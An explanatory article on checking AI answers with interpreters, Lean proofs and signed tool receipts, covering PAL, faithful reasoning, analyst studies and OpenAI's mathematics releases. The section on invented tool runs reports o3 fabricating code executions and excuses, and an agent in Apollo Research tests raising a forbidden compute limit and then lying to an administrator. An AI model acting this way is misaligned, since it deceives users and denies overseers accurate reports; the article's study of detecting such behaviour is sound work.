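L⁺ = loss(call with its result)

L⁻ = the smaller of loss(no call) and loss(call without its result)

loss(inserted text) = −Σ weight × log P(next token | inserted text, earlier tokens)

The sum runs over the tokens after the call. Their weights fall from 5/15 for the first token to 1/15 for the fifth, and later tokens have zero weight. Because the weights add up to 1, a result that makes each of the five tokens five times as likely lowers the loss by log 5, or about 1.6. L⁻ includes the call without its result because the text of a call can help predict what comes next, and the researchers wanted to keep only calls whose results helped.

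The threshold τ controls how strict the filter is, and raising it from 0.5 to 2 reduced the number of calculator examples from 3,680 to 138. One call that scored well, at 1.59, divided two temperatures of Venus just before the text stated their ratio. In a medical text that mentioned "85 patients (23%)", GPT-J inserted `Calculator(85 / 23)`. The calculator correctly returned 3.70, but the number is meaningless because 23 is a percentage. The result didn't help predict the next figure in the text, 65%, and the call scored −0.02, so any positive threshold would remove it.

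The filter tests whether a result helps with prediction, which is only roughly the same as whether the call makes sense. A Wikipedia search for "Fast train success" in an advertisement returned an entry about a song and still scored 0.92.

After training on the text with the remaining calls, the model could use the tools by itself. It solved 40.4%, 29.4% and 44.0% of the problems in three sets of maths word problems, compared with 14.8%, 6.3% and 15.0% when the researchers blocked its calls. GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger, solved at most 19.8% of any set.

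A reader can repeat a call to Toolformer's calculator and get the same result. The calendar's output changes daily, however, and the question-answering and translation tools are themselves language models. Toolformer made at most one call per question in these tests, and it had not learned to pass one tool's output to another.

### A program instead of a single call

A single program can carry out several steps. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022), short for "program-aided language models", used this in a method that needs no extra training. The researchers gave a model a few example questions, each followed by a Python program that solves it but not by the answer. For each new question, the model wrote a program in the same style. A Python interpreter ran the program and returned the result as the answer, so the model never wrote the final number.

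In one of the paper's problems, a bakery bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and then gets 6 back from a grocery store. The task is to find how many loaves are left.

A model that reasons in prose might write that the bakery sold 93 + 39 = 122 loaves, so 200 − 122 + 6 = 84 are left. This plan is right, but 93 + 39 is 132. (The slip is invented for illustration.) In a program, the interpreter does the addition:

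```
baked = 200
sold_morning = 93
sold_afternoon = 39
returned = 6
print(baked - sold_morning - sold_afternoon + returned)
```

This prints 74, the correct answer. Now suppose that the model misreads the question and takes the 6 returned loaves as 6 more that have left the bakery. The last line becomes:

```
print(baked - sold_morning - sold_afternoon - returned)
```

The program runs without an error message and prints 62 on any computer. The mistake is plausible, since the model in the paper's example of prose reasoning wrote 200 − 132 − 6 = 62. That arithmetic was correct, so an interpreter could not have helped.

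Models often work out more of the answer in this step than the finished program suggests. In another of the paper's examples, someone has a chair, two potatoes, a cauliflower, a lettuce, two tables, a cabbage, two onions and three fridges, and asks how many vegetables that makes. The program lists the vegetables with their quantities and adds them up to get 7. Python does the adding, but the model has already decided which items are vegetables, so Python would have returned 5 if the model had left out the onions.

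### What the interpreter contributed

Gao and colleagues tested PAL with Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, on 13 tasks: eight sets of maths word problems, three kinds of question about objects and dates, and two other tasks, including counting vegetables. PAL did better on all of them than Codex did when reasoning in prose. It also beat PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, on every task for which the researchers had PaLM results. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly on six of the tasks.

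| Task | PaLM, prose | Codex, prose | Codex with PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 56.9 | 65.6 | 72.0 |
| GSM-Hard (the same with large numbers) | no result | 23.1 | 61.2 |
| One-step arithmetic problems | 94.1 | 91.9 | 94.6 |
| Questions about a table of penguins | 65.1 | 79.2 | 93.3 |
| Working out dates | 65.3 | 64.8 | 76.2 |
| Counting objects | no result | 73.0 | 96.7 |

The paper's headline result is PAL's gain of 15 percentage points over PaLM on GSM8K. Almost 9 of those points come from using a different model, since Codex beat PaLM by that much when both reasoned in prose. Writing programs added the other 6.4 points. When the researchers had Codex write 40 programs per question and took the most common answer, PAL scored 80.4%, compared with 78.0% for Codex reasoning in prose with the same voting.

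In another test, Codex wrote a program as before but had to predict the output itself instead of having Python run it. Its score on GSM8K fell to 23.2%, close to the 19.7% it achieved when it answered without any reasoning. So Codex could often write a correct program but couldn't correctly predict its output.

The program's variable names and comments also mattered. When the researchers replaced names such as `money_left` with single letters, PAL's score fell from 71.8% to 59.0%, and adding comments that explained the letters brought it back to 69.0%. Names and comments don't affect how Python runs a program, so the lower score came from errors in the programs the model wrote. Readers also need descriptive names to check a program.

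PAL requires a model that is good at coding. With `text-davinci-001`, an early OpenAI model for ordinary text, PAL solved 8.6% of GSM8K problems, while reasoning in prose solved 26.5%. With `text-davinci-003`, PAL solved 69.8% and prose 65.3%.

### The test with large numbers

About half of the numbers in GSM8K are whole numbers from 0 to 8, which makes the arithmetic easy. For GSM-Hard, Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each question with a random number of up to seven digits. Prose reasoning lost about two-thirds of its score, and PAL lost about a seventh. (The paper gives slightly different scores in its text and its table, but PAL leads by about 40 points in both.)

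The researchers compared 25 of Codex's prose solutions with its solutions to the original questions. In 16 cases, the reasoning was nearly identical, which suggests that arithmetic was the main problem. One question was about the price of a bag after a 5% discount. With a marked price of $140, Codex correctly answered $133. With a price of $3,921,772.07, it again took 95% of the price but got $3,730,654.07, almost $5,000 too much.

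PAL's score fell from 72.0% to 61.2% when the problems used larger numbers. Python handles a seven-digit number as easily as a one-digit number, so the drop suggests either that the large numbers led Codex to write worse programs or that the answer key has errors.

The answer key is a weak point of this test. Checking 1,319 answers by hand was impractical, so the researchers mostly used PAL's own programs. If a program had answered the original question correctly, they reran it with the large number and recorded the output as the correct answer. They worked out the last 50 answers by hand. A faulty program can be right by luck with small numbers, and PAL might then be marked correct for repeating the mistake with a large one. The researchers reviewed 25 of the programs and found no such case, so these errors are unlikely to account for much of PAL's lead.

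Some of the questions stopped making sense. One asks how many yellow bumper cars a rink has, given that 12 of its 75 cars are red. The new version changes the number of red cars to 9,318,738 but keeps the total at 75. A program with the original formula gives −46,593,607 yellow cars, without a warning that a number of cars can't be negative.

### A benchmark that current models have outgrown

GSM8K contains about 8,500 school maths problems written by people. In *Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey*, Plaat, Wong and colleagues (2024) report a score of 15.6% for the original GPT-3 and 46.9% with step-by-step reasoning. They expected harder tests to replace GSM8K as models improved. In 2023, GPT-4 had already scored at least 95% on four of five sets of word problems when writing programs for a solver to run.

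GSM8K no longer distinguishes between current models, and PAL's lead in 2022 doesn't show how much accuracy a 2026 model gains from an interpreter. The program is still useful for checking the answer, however good models become at arithmetic.

### An answer that follows from its program

The GPT-4 result comes from Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They were more interested in whether a model's stated reasoning had produced its answer than in accuracy. When a model reasons in prose, it writes the reasoning and the answer as one continuous text, and the answer doesn't have to follow from the reasoning. In one of their examples, the model answers 0, which appears nowhere in its reasoning.

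The method has two stages. In the translation stage, the model turns the question into a mixture of comments and code. The comments split the question into smaller ones, note which of these depend on others, and give the support for each step, often a phrase from the original question. In the problem-solving stage, software that follows fixed rules runs the code and returns the answer.

The code can also be in languages other than Python. For a question about whether a pear would sink in water, the model writes the densities of a pear and of water as facts in Datalog, a language for logical rules, and the software compares them. For a family story in which Gabrielle has a daughter, Dorothy, who has a son, Vincent, the model records the two relationships, and a small program applies the rule that a daughter's son is a grandson.

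The system produces an answer only by running the code, so the answer is guaranteed to be faithful to the code. This is a stronger guarantee than any citation in the previous sections offers. If the code subtracts the 6 returned loaves, the user can be certain that the subtraction is why the answer is 62.

The guarantee applies only after the code has been written. Lyu and colleagues call the translation stage "still opaque", since nobody can tell from the output why the model chose to subtract the loaves. The method also doesn't ensure that the comments match the code. The model could write a correct comment that the returned loaves go back on the shelf, then subtract them in the next line, and a user who read only the comments would approve the program.

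*Logic-LM* (2023) has models translate logic puzzles for a solver and guarantees faithful reasoning only if the model has formulated the problem correctly.

The code may also contain claims that the model supplied from its training. Lyu and colleagues' system correctly answered that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, but one of its steps claimed that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India. Software that applies logical rules accepts such a statement as if it were true. The code gives no source for the pear's density, which a careful reader would want.

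To find out how often a right answer comes from wrong reasoning, the researchers showed crowdworkers the code and comments behind correct answers. The workers judged the reasoning fully correct for more than 90% of the answers to maths problems, but only 66.7% of the answers to StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that includes the one about Karachi. Wrong reasoning can easily lead to the right answer when there are only two choices.

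People can also misjudge code that they are shown. On the questions about dates, about 42% of the solutions that the crowdworkers marked as wrong were right. Some workers thought the code misused a Python library, and others objected that there was a better way to reach the answer.

With Codex, the method beat prose reasoning on nine of ten sets of questions. The exception was StrategyQA, where accuracy fell from 72.5% to 63.0%. Those questions are hard mostly because they require knowing the facts, and Codex often made syntax errors in Datalog, probably because it had seen little of it in training.

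### Checking an analysis that an assistant wrote

Word problems contain all their numbers and have one correct answer, but people who use assistants for real work more often upload a spreadsheet and ask a question with several reasonable readings. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) describe a fictional analyst, Alex, who works for an online seller and wants to know how many different products customers bought in November and later returned. He asks an assistant how many "items" were returned, and it runs code and answers 5.

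The data contain two returned orders, each for a different product, with five units between them. In Python, the two readings might look like this, where `sku` is the product's identifier:

```
returned = november[november["order_status"] == "Returned to Seller"]
print(returned["quantity"].sum())
print(returned["sku"].nunique())
```

The second line counts units and prints 5. The third counts different products and prints 2, which is what Alex wanted. Both lines count correctly, and nothing in the data shows which one matches his question. Alex reads the assistant's explanation, skims the code and accepts the 5. He discovers the mistake only when two colleagues do the analysis themselves and both get 2.

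If each order had been for a single unit, both lines would have printed 2, and the error would have stayed hidden until a customer returned several units of the same product. Programmers call this a silent error because the code runs normally and the result looks plausible. People make such mistakes too. In the paper's description of how Alex's colleagues got the right answer, the colleagues select the orders marked "Delivered to Buyer", although they are looking for returns.

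Gu and colleagues then observed 22 professional analysts as they checked assistants' answers about real datasets. The researchers told the analysts that an intern had written the questions. The screen showed a plain-language explanation, commented code, charts, and intermediate data tables that the analysts could search, sort and filter. They couldn't ask the assistant anything, so the study covers only how they used what was on the screen.

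Most analysts started with the procedure to find out what the assistant had done. When something looked wrong, they often checked whether the values in the data made sense. They also used each to understand the other, for example by looking at a table to work out what a line of code did. An assistant that shows only its code therefore leaves out data that analysts rely on. Alex, too, finally understood his mistake by looking at a table of intermediate data in a colleague's work.

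According to the summary in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026), the analysts' backgrounds affected what they looked at. Those comfortable with code read it directly, while others preferred the explanation or went back to the original data when they weren't sure where an intermediate result had come from. The explanation is the easiest to read but the weakest evidence, because the model writes it and the interpreter never runs it.

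The 2026 paper extends this work to biologists who have an AI agent analyse images of their own tissue samples. They may need to check an analysis against the images, because a program can count cells perfectly even when earlier software has outlined them in the wrong places. The paper also cites a survey of 162 people who build software with AI assistance. Respondents were broadly aware that generated code can be risky, but the ways they reported checking it varied with their experience.

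These studies describe how people check code but don't measure how often current assistants' code is silently wrong. That rate would be hard to measure, because researchers would first have to establish what each user meant by a question such as Alex's. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes, however, that small errors in translating a question into symbols can severely affect a solver's result, and that the translation can lose information needed to solve the problem. Gu and colleagues expect misreadings to persist however good the models become, because ordinary language is ambiguous.

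### Rerunning the program and checking what it computes

Rerunning code confirms its output but not that the code answers the user's question, as the clinic program showed. Rerunning can also reveal that the assistant miscopied a result into its answer or reported one from a run that never happened. The table sorts the mistakes an assistant could make when comparing the two clinics. The correct answer is Ashgrove, by 7 percentage points.

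| Mistake | Would rerunning reveal it? | What would reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The program prints 7.0, but the answer says 9 | Yes | Comparing the output with the answer |
| The program has 421 vaccinated patients instead of 412 | No | Comparing the inputs with the report |
| The program divides by registered patients | No | Comparing the formula with the question |
| The figures are from an earlier winter | No | Checking the date of the source |

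PAL rules out the first mistake because the interpreter's output is the answer, but an assistant that writes a sentence after receiving the output can still make that mistake.

A user who can't read Python can still test a formula by changing an input. If the grocery store returned 10 loaves instead of 6, the bakery should have more bread left. The correct program's answer rises from 74 to 78, but the answer from the program based on a misreading falls from 62 to 58. The health official can do the same with Ashgrove's number of registered patients, which shouldn't affect the rate among eligible patients. If the result changes, the program is using the wrong column.

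This test depends on the user knowing how the answer should change. Alex might enter a third returned order, for one unit of a new product, and see the answer go from 5 to 6. He would expect an increase of one, so he'd notice nothing wrong. To find the problem, he would have to add a second unit of a product already returned, and he'd probably think of that only if he already suspected the confusion between units and products.

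Another partial remedy is to have the model write several programs and use the most common answer. This helps when mistakes vary between attempts, and it raised PAL's accuracy on GSM8K from 72.0% to 80.4%. But if the model reads "items" as units every time, all 40 programs will return 5, and the user may trust the wrong answer more because the programs agree. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that further attempts can reduce random variation without correcting a shared error.

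An assistant could instead state how it interpreted the question before giving the result, for example, "I counted units, so three returned copies of one product count as three." Gu and colleagues recommend that assistants communicate their operations and their assumptions about the data. Alex could have corrected that interpretation without opening the code. He would still need to check that the code matches the description, which he could do by counting the two returned orders himself. With two million orders, he would have to rely on the code or on a small sample. Mathematicians who use proof checkers have a similar problem, because the software checks the proof of a formal statement, which may not match what they meant.

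## Proofs checked by Lean

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. A small program inside it, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. A Python interpreter, by contrast, runs a calculation without checking the reasoning behind it.

### What the kernel checks

This theorem states that the sum of two even numbers is even:

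```
theorem sum_of_evens (m n a b : Nat)
    (hm : m = 2 * a) (hn : n = 2 * b) :
    m + n = 2 * (a + b) := by
  rw [hm, hn, Nat.mul_add]
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement. The letters a, b, m and n stand for natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). The assumptions, labelled `hm` and `hn`, are that m is twice a and n is twice b, so m and n are both even. The conclusion is that m + n is twice (a + b).

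The last line is the proof. The command `rw`, short for "rewrite", replaces m with 2 × a and n with 2 × b, then multiplies out the right-hand side using `Nat.mul_add`, a theorem that comes with Lean. The two sides are now identical, which completes the proof.

Lean expands this line into a detailed proof in which every step names the rule or earlier theorem that justifies it. The kernel checks each step and confirms that the proof ends in exactly the statement above. If the user leaves out `hn`, the left side still contains n, and Lean reports an error. The kernel applies the same checks whoever wrote the proof, so a language model can submit thousands of bad attempts without harm. A fault in the kernel could let a false proof through, but the kernel is small enough for experts to inspect, and programmers have written separate checkers that can recheck the proof.

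There are two ways to get a theorem past Lean without a full proof. One is to write `sorry` in place of a missing step. Lean then treats the step as done and prints a warning. Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems shows this warning on a problem it displays without a proof. The other is to add an axiom, a statement that Lean takes as true without proof. Adding the axiom that 0 equals 1, for example, makes it possible to prove any statement.

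A user can detect both with one command:

```
#print axioms sum_of_evens
```

Lean's `#print axioms` command lists every axiom that a proof relies on, including those behind the earlier theorems it uses. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs at most three axioms, called `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. A missing step appears as `sorryAx`, and any other axiom in the list is a reason to examine the proof more closely.

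Counting the uses of `sorry` is a weaker test, because a file without `sorry` can still depend on an added axiom. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results with Lean proofs, and Quartz (2026) took the absence of `sorry` to mean that every step was verified.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Suppose the health official asks an assistant to compare the two clinics' vaccination rates in Lean, and it produces this:

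```
theorem same_rate : 412 / 515 = 657 / 900 := rfl
```

The proof, `rfl`, has Lean compute both sides and check that they match. The kernel accepts it, and the list of axioms contains nothing suspicious. But the rates are 80% and 73%. Lean treats plain numbers like these as natural numbers, and dividing them drops the remainder, so both sides are 0 and Lean has proved only that 0 equals 0.

The statement she needed uses fractions, which Lean writes as ℚ:

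```
theorem ashgrove_higher : (412 / 515 : ℚ) > 657 / 900 := by norm_num
```

She could have found the problem by evaluating `412 / 515` in Lean, which returns 0. Trying a simple case is as useful in Lean as changing an input is in a Python program.

A wrong formal statement is harder to notice when it seems to confirm what the reader hoped for. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A correct formal version says that for each such number n there are numbers p and q that are both prime and add up to n. If the writer uses the symbol for "if … then" instead of "and", the statement says only that there are numbers p and q which, if they are both prime, add up to n. Choosing 0 for both proves this in one line, because 0 isn't prime and so the condition isn't met.

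Specialists, too, sometimes write Lean statements that don't match the original problem. *Formal Conjectures*, Google DeepMind's public collection of conjectures written in Lean, invites contributors to report and correct these errors.

Definitions can also mislead readers. If a file defines "prime" so that 1 counts, its theorems about primes may look normal but mean something else. A reader has to check the definitions in the statement, and the definitions those rely on, until they reach ones they trust. Many of these come from mathlib, Lean's main library, which is widely used.

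Reading a formal statement is still much less work than checking a proof. OpenAI's August results fill a 249-page document, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). Someone who trusts Lean's kernel can skip the arguments and read only the formal statements of the ten results and their definitions, but needs to know enough mathematics and Lean to tell whether they match OpenAI's claims.

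### AlphaProof and the olympiad

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, uses Lean while it looks for a proof as well as at the end. It combines a language model with AlphaZero, a learning method that had earlier mastered chess and Go. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how it trained:

1. A version of the Gemini model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean.
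2. AlphaProof searched through possible proof steps in Lean, trying to prove or disprove each statement.
3. Whenever it found a proof that Lean accepted, training made the model more likely to take similar steps on later, harder problems.

A bad translation does little harm during training, since the system can still learn from the altered problem. In a competition, it could lead the system to solve the wrong problem. For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, people translated the problems into Lean by hand.

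AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the contest's hardest, which only five students solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, but neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. The comparison with students favors the systems, which took up to three days on some problems, while students had two sessions of four and a half hours. *Nature* published AlphaProof's method in November 2025. According to Nature Asia's summary of the article (2025), AlphaProof has limitations on other kinds of difficult problem.

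By July 2025, models could do better without Lean. *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that an OpenAI model solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It worked in ordinary language, within the students' time limit and without tools. Former medallists graded the answers, which is practical for six problems, but there are too few experts to check hundreds of research papers quickly.

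### When the Lean proof and the paper differ

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the motion of a fluid can break down. It published a paper and a version in Lean. Producing and checking the Lean version took 17 hours with GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimated that people would have needed 132,800 hours to formalize the 166-page paper. He assumed that a page of research takes 20 times as much effort as a textbook page, so his estimate is only a rough guess, but it helps explain why mathematicians have formalized so little new research.

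Readers also had to check which statement OpenAI had proved. The official problem description lists four, labelled A to D, and OpenAI claimed C and D. In its result, the fluid starts at rest and is set moving by an outside force, which statement C allows. Even if the proof was sound, a reader who assumed that no outside force acted on the fluid would have misunderstood the theorem.

A month later, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the paper with the Lean code in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that they don't match. They explain the danger with a school-level example, the true theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, that product is −1, while the original expression is 1. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean. It returned a valid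 proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. Someone who saw only that the Lean version had passed would think the written proof was correct.

An estimate in Lemma 8.6 of the Navier–Stokes paper limits the size of a function's derivatives using up to four further derivatives of the input. The closest result in the Lean code needs five, which makes it weaker, and its proof uses a different infinite series. The researchers do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, as reported in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

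A reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the Lean version once she has checked that it states the theorem correctly, but a mathematician who wants to use Lemma 8.6 in her own work has to check the paper's proof herself.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer program can guarantee a faithful translation of every mathematical text, because resolving the ambiguities is harder than any problem a computer can solve. Since this result is about all possible texts, an expert can still compare one theorem with its formal version.

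### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation in which the model attempted about 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the company has formalized "many of the proofs" in Lean and will add more. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. If each family has one main result, roughly 156 main results had a Lean proof and 216 did not.

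OpenAI acknowledges that some of the results without a Lean proof could contain errors. A day after releasing 722 manuscripts, it withdrew three because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases repairing proofs or correcting claims. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, said OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

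According to the same article, Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He considered seven relevant and found only one that was formally verified. That is far below 42%, perhaps because the 42% is a share of main results, not manuscripts, or because number theory is harder to formalize. Buzzard expected mathematicians to take time to accept the results.

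Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable but thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), he is most worried about the proofs without Lean versions. The writing makes them hard to review. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, and a colleague of Monash University mathematician Melissa Lee couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Hector Pasten, in Chile, was more positive and found that the manuscripts he looked at cited other people's work better.

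Outsiders have made more progress with the Lean files because they can run them. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compiled 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects and measured the proofs. In 40% of them, the intermediate claims made the proof longer, compared with 13% in mathlib. The extra length doesn't make a proof less valid, but it does make it harder to learn from.

The most famous claims, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve efficiently, still need outside confirmation. The independent group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release had not endorsed the findings, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

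On 26 October, OpenAI claimed a result on Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, but gave outsiders even less to check. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists considered it. According to the Hindustan Times, the committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it.

### Questions that Lean can't settle

Lean can check a statement only if every term in it has a formal definition. This requirement suits pure mathematics and some questions about computer systems well. Cook suggests using formal proofs to verify that a set of security policies is consistent. Even in mathematics, though, only a tiny proportion of the research literature exists in Lean, so a model often lacks the earlier theorems it would need, according to a passage quoted in a discussion by the Lean community (2026). According to the same passage,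 many open problems are vaguely worded, and an expert still has to judge whether a formal proof addresses the intended meaning.

Most everyday questions depend on facts that no proof can supply. To put the invented museum's history into Lean, someone would have to add its opening date as an assumption. If they copied the misprinted date of 1931 from the town's website, Lean would accept a valid proof that the museum wasn't yet open in 1920. Questions such as whether the museum is worth visiting also lack an agreed definition to start from.

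The official's question is unusually well suited to a Lean proof because answering it involves comparing two fractions. If she asks instead why Ashgrove did better, she will need evidence about the clinics and their patients.

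## Invented tool runs and signed tool records

A result from Python or Lean is evidence only if the software really ran, and models sometimes report runs that never happened. In April 2025, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce described many such cases in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. Transluce tested a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that had no tool for running code, but the model often claimed to have run some. In 71 transcripts, it claimed to have run code on a laptop outside ChatGPT.

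Transluce collected more than 1,000 conversations with the model, with people playing the user in some and AI systems in others. In one, the user asked for a random prime number. The model gave a long number, claimed to have tested it with a Python library, and showed the program's supposed output, including how long it took. The number was divisible by 3, which anyone can check by adding up its digits. When the user pointed this out, the model blamed a typing mistake. It then claimed that it had found a real prime but lost it through a clipboard error, and couldn't recover it because it had closed the Python interpreter.

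Transluce found the same behaviour in o1 and o3-mini, two earlier OpenAI reasoning models, and less of it in OpenAI's GPT models. It suggested several explanations. Training that rewards only correct final answers may encourage guessing. Imitating a code tool may also help a model solve some training problems, even though it misleads users elsewhere. These models also lose their private reasoning from earlier turns, so when a user asks how they reached an answer, they may invent a plausible account.

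### False reports about real tools

The released version of o3 can run Python and search the web, according to the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (April 2025). A user who reads "I checked this in Python" therefore can't tell from the sentence whether the model ran any code.

A model can also misreport a tool call it did make. The system card describes tests by Apollo Research, an organization that looks for deception in AI systems. The researchers gave the models a goal and strongly pushed them to pursue it. In one test, an agent had 100 compute credits, too few for an urgent training job, and was told not to change the limit. It raised the limit to 500 and ran the job. When an administrator asked about the unusual usage, the agent said it had stayed within the original limit, and it made up another reason for the job's success.

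Later evaluations measure deception in general and don't count invented tool runs separately. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, o3 acted covertly in 5.12% of cases on average across 24 test environments, and GPT-5 in 2.46%. One test gives the model one tool to take measurements and another to report them to an auditor, then checks whether the model misreports them.

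OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 Thinking for several deceptive behaviours, most of which it had first discussed in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). A later addition was "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which OpenAI had already seen in GPT-5.1 Thinking. Judging by the name, the model did run the calculator in those cases, so proof of the run would not expose the problem.

A model's report that it used a tool does not prove that it did, and neither does printed output, since o3 made that up too. Evidence that the tool ran has to come from the runtime, the software around the model that executes its tool calls. With the runtime's record of the changed limit, the administrator would not have needed to ask the agent.

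### What a tool receipt contains

A tool receipt is a record of a tool call that the runtime makes and protects against alteration. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system called NabaOS that creates one receipt for every call. The table explains the paper's example, a receipt for an email search:

| Field | What it holds in the example |
|---|---|
| `id` | An identifier that no other receipt has |
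| `tool_name` | The name of the email search tool |
| `input_hash` | A fingerprint of the search request |
| `output_hash` | A fingerprint of the search results |
| `result_count` | The number of emails found, which is 3 |
| `facts` | Alice as the sender, and the subject line "Deadline update" |
| `timestamp_ms` | The time of the search |
| `duration_ms` | How long the search took, which is 150 milliseconds |
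| `signature` | A code that the runtime computes with a secret key from the identifier, the tool's name, both fingerprints and the time |

Each fingerprint is a short code that SHA-256, a standard formula, computes from text of any length. Changing one character of the text changes the fingerprint, so users can later use `output_hash` to check whether a stored copy of the search results matches the original.

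The signature comes from HMAC, a method that computes a fingerprint from the data and a secret key. The runtime keeps the key out of the model's input, so a model that writes a fake receipt can't work out the matching signature.

Basu writes that changing the number of results would invalidate the signature, but the paper's formula for the signature leaves out both `result_count` and `facts`. If someone changed the result count from 3 to 5 in a stored receipt, the signature would still match. Only a person who had the original output and recounted the emails would find the change. Adding the two fields to the formula would fix this.

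The zero-knowledge proofs in the paper's title are a cryptographic method for proving that a particular model produced a particular output. Basu objects that such a proof takes minutes per query, while checking receipts added less than 15 milliseconds per response. Basu also objects that the proof doesn't show the output is true, because a model can run exactly as designed and still output something false.

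### Three emails from Alice

Suppose a user asks an assistant to check for messages from Alice. The runtime searches the mailbox, finds three emails and creates the receipt above. It then gives the model the search results and the receipt's identifier, with an instruction to label each factual claim by its origin. The six labels are direct tool output, inference, comparison, an outside source, an empty result, and no evidence. Basu took them from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, which classified the ways people come to know things.

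After the model has answered, the software compares its claims with the receipt:

| Claim | Check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Alice sent you 3 emails | The receipt exists, its signature is valid and its count is 3 | Passes |
| Alice sent you 5 emails | The count is 3 | Fails |
| There are no emails from Alice | The count is not 0 | Fails |
| Alice seems worried about the deadline | The receipt records emails from Alice | Passes, labelled as an inference |
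| A claim that cites a calendar search that never ran | No such receipt exists | Fails |

The user then sees the answer with ratings that range from "Fully Verified" to "Ungrounded".

Basu's opening example is "you have 3 emails from Alice about the deadline". The count and the sender match the sample receipt, but the receipt records only one subject line for the three emails, so it doesn't show whether the other two are about the deadline.

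For the pre-release o3, the runtime would have had no receipts for code, so none could have matched the model's claims. It would still have had to recognize "I ran this on my laptop" as a claim about a tool. This is harder than looking up an invented identifier, and NabaOS relies partly on the model to label its own claims. Claude supplied these labels in about 92% of responses and open models in about 85%. When the labels are missing, NabaOS treats the whole response as having no evidence, which is safe but not very informative.

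### Detection rates on planted errors

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 made-up scenarios in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Two-thirds contained a planted error, with 200 examples of each of six kinds. The table compares NabaOS with a small classifier that looks for signs of invention in the response.

| Planted error | NabaOS | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Invented tool call | 94.2% | 65% |
| False report that nothing was found | 91.3% | 60% |
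| Wrong fact | 89.1% | 68% |
| Wrong count | 87.6% | 71% |
| Inference presented as fact | 82.3% | 72% |
| Invented source | 78.4% | 58% |

NabaOS also raised a false alarm on 4% of the scenarios without errors. The paper's overall detection rate is 91%, but each kind of error was equally common, so the overall rate should be the average of the six rates, which is about 87%.

These results probably overstate how well NabaOS would detect real errors. Basu, the paper's only author, designed the detector, chose the kinds of error and planted them using fixed recipes. For example, the recipe for an invented tool call inserts an identifier that has no receipt, which is exactly what NabaOS checks for. Three annotators labelled the scenarios and largely agreed (kappa 0.87), but their agreement doesn't show that the planted errors resemble real ones. Basu acknowledges that real errors may be subtler.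 NabaOS also missed 5.8% of the invented calls, which is odd because looking up an identifier should give a definite answer every time.

NabaOS has no receipts to check when an outside agent makes its own tool calls, as some web-browsing agents do. It then opens the cited pages and repeats the calculations instead, which takes longer.

### Tying a claim to the run that produced it

A genuine receipt can end up attached to the wrong claim. Suppose the health official's agent runs twice, once on last winter's report and once on the report from the winter before. Each run produces an accurate quote and an intact log. If a software bug attaches the first run's quote and log to the second run's answer, the quote still matches its source and the log is still unaltered, so checking each record separately would not reveal the error.

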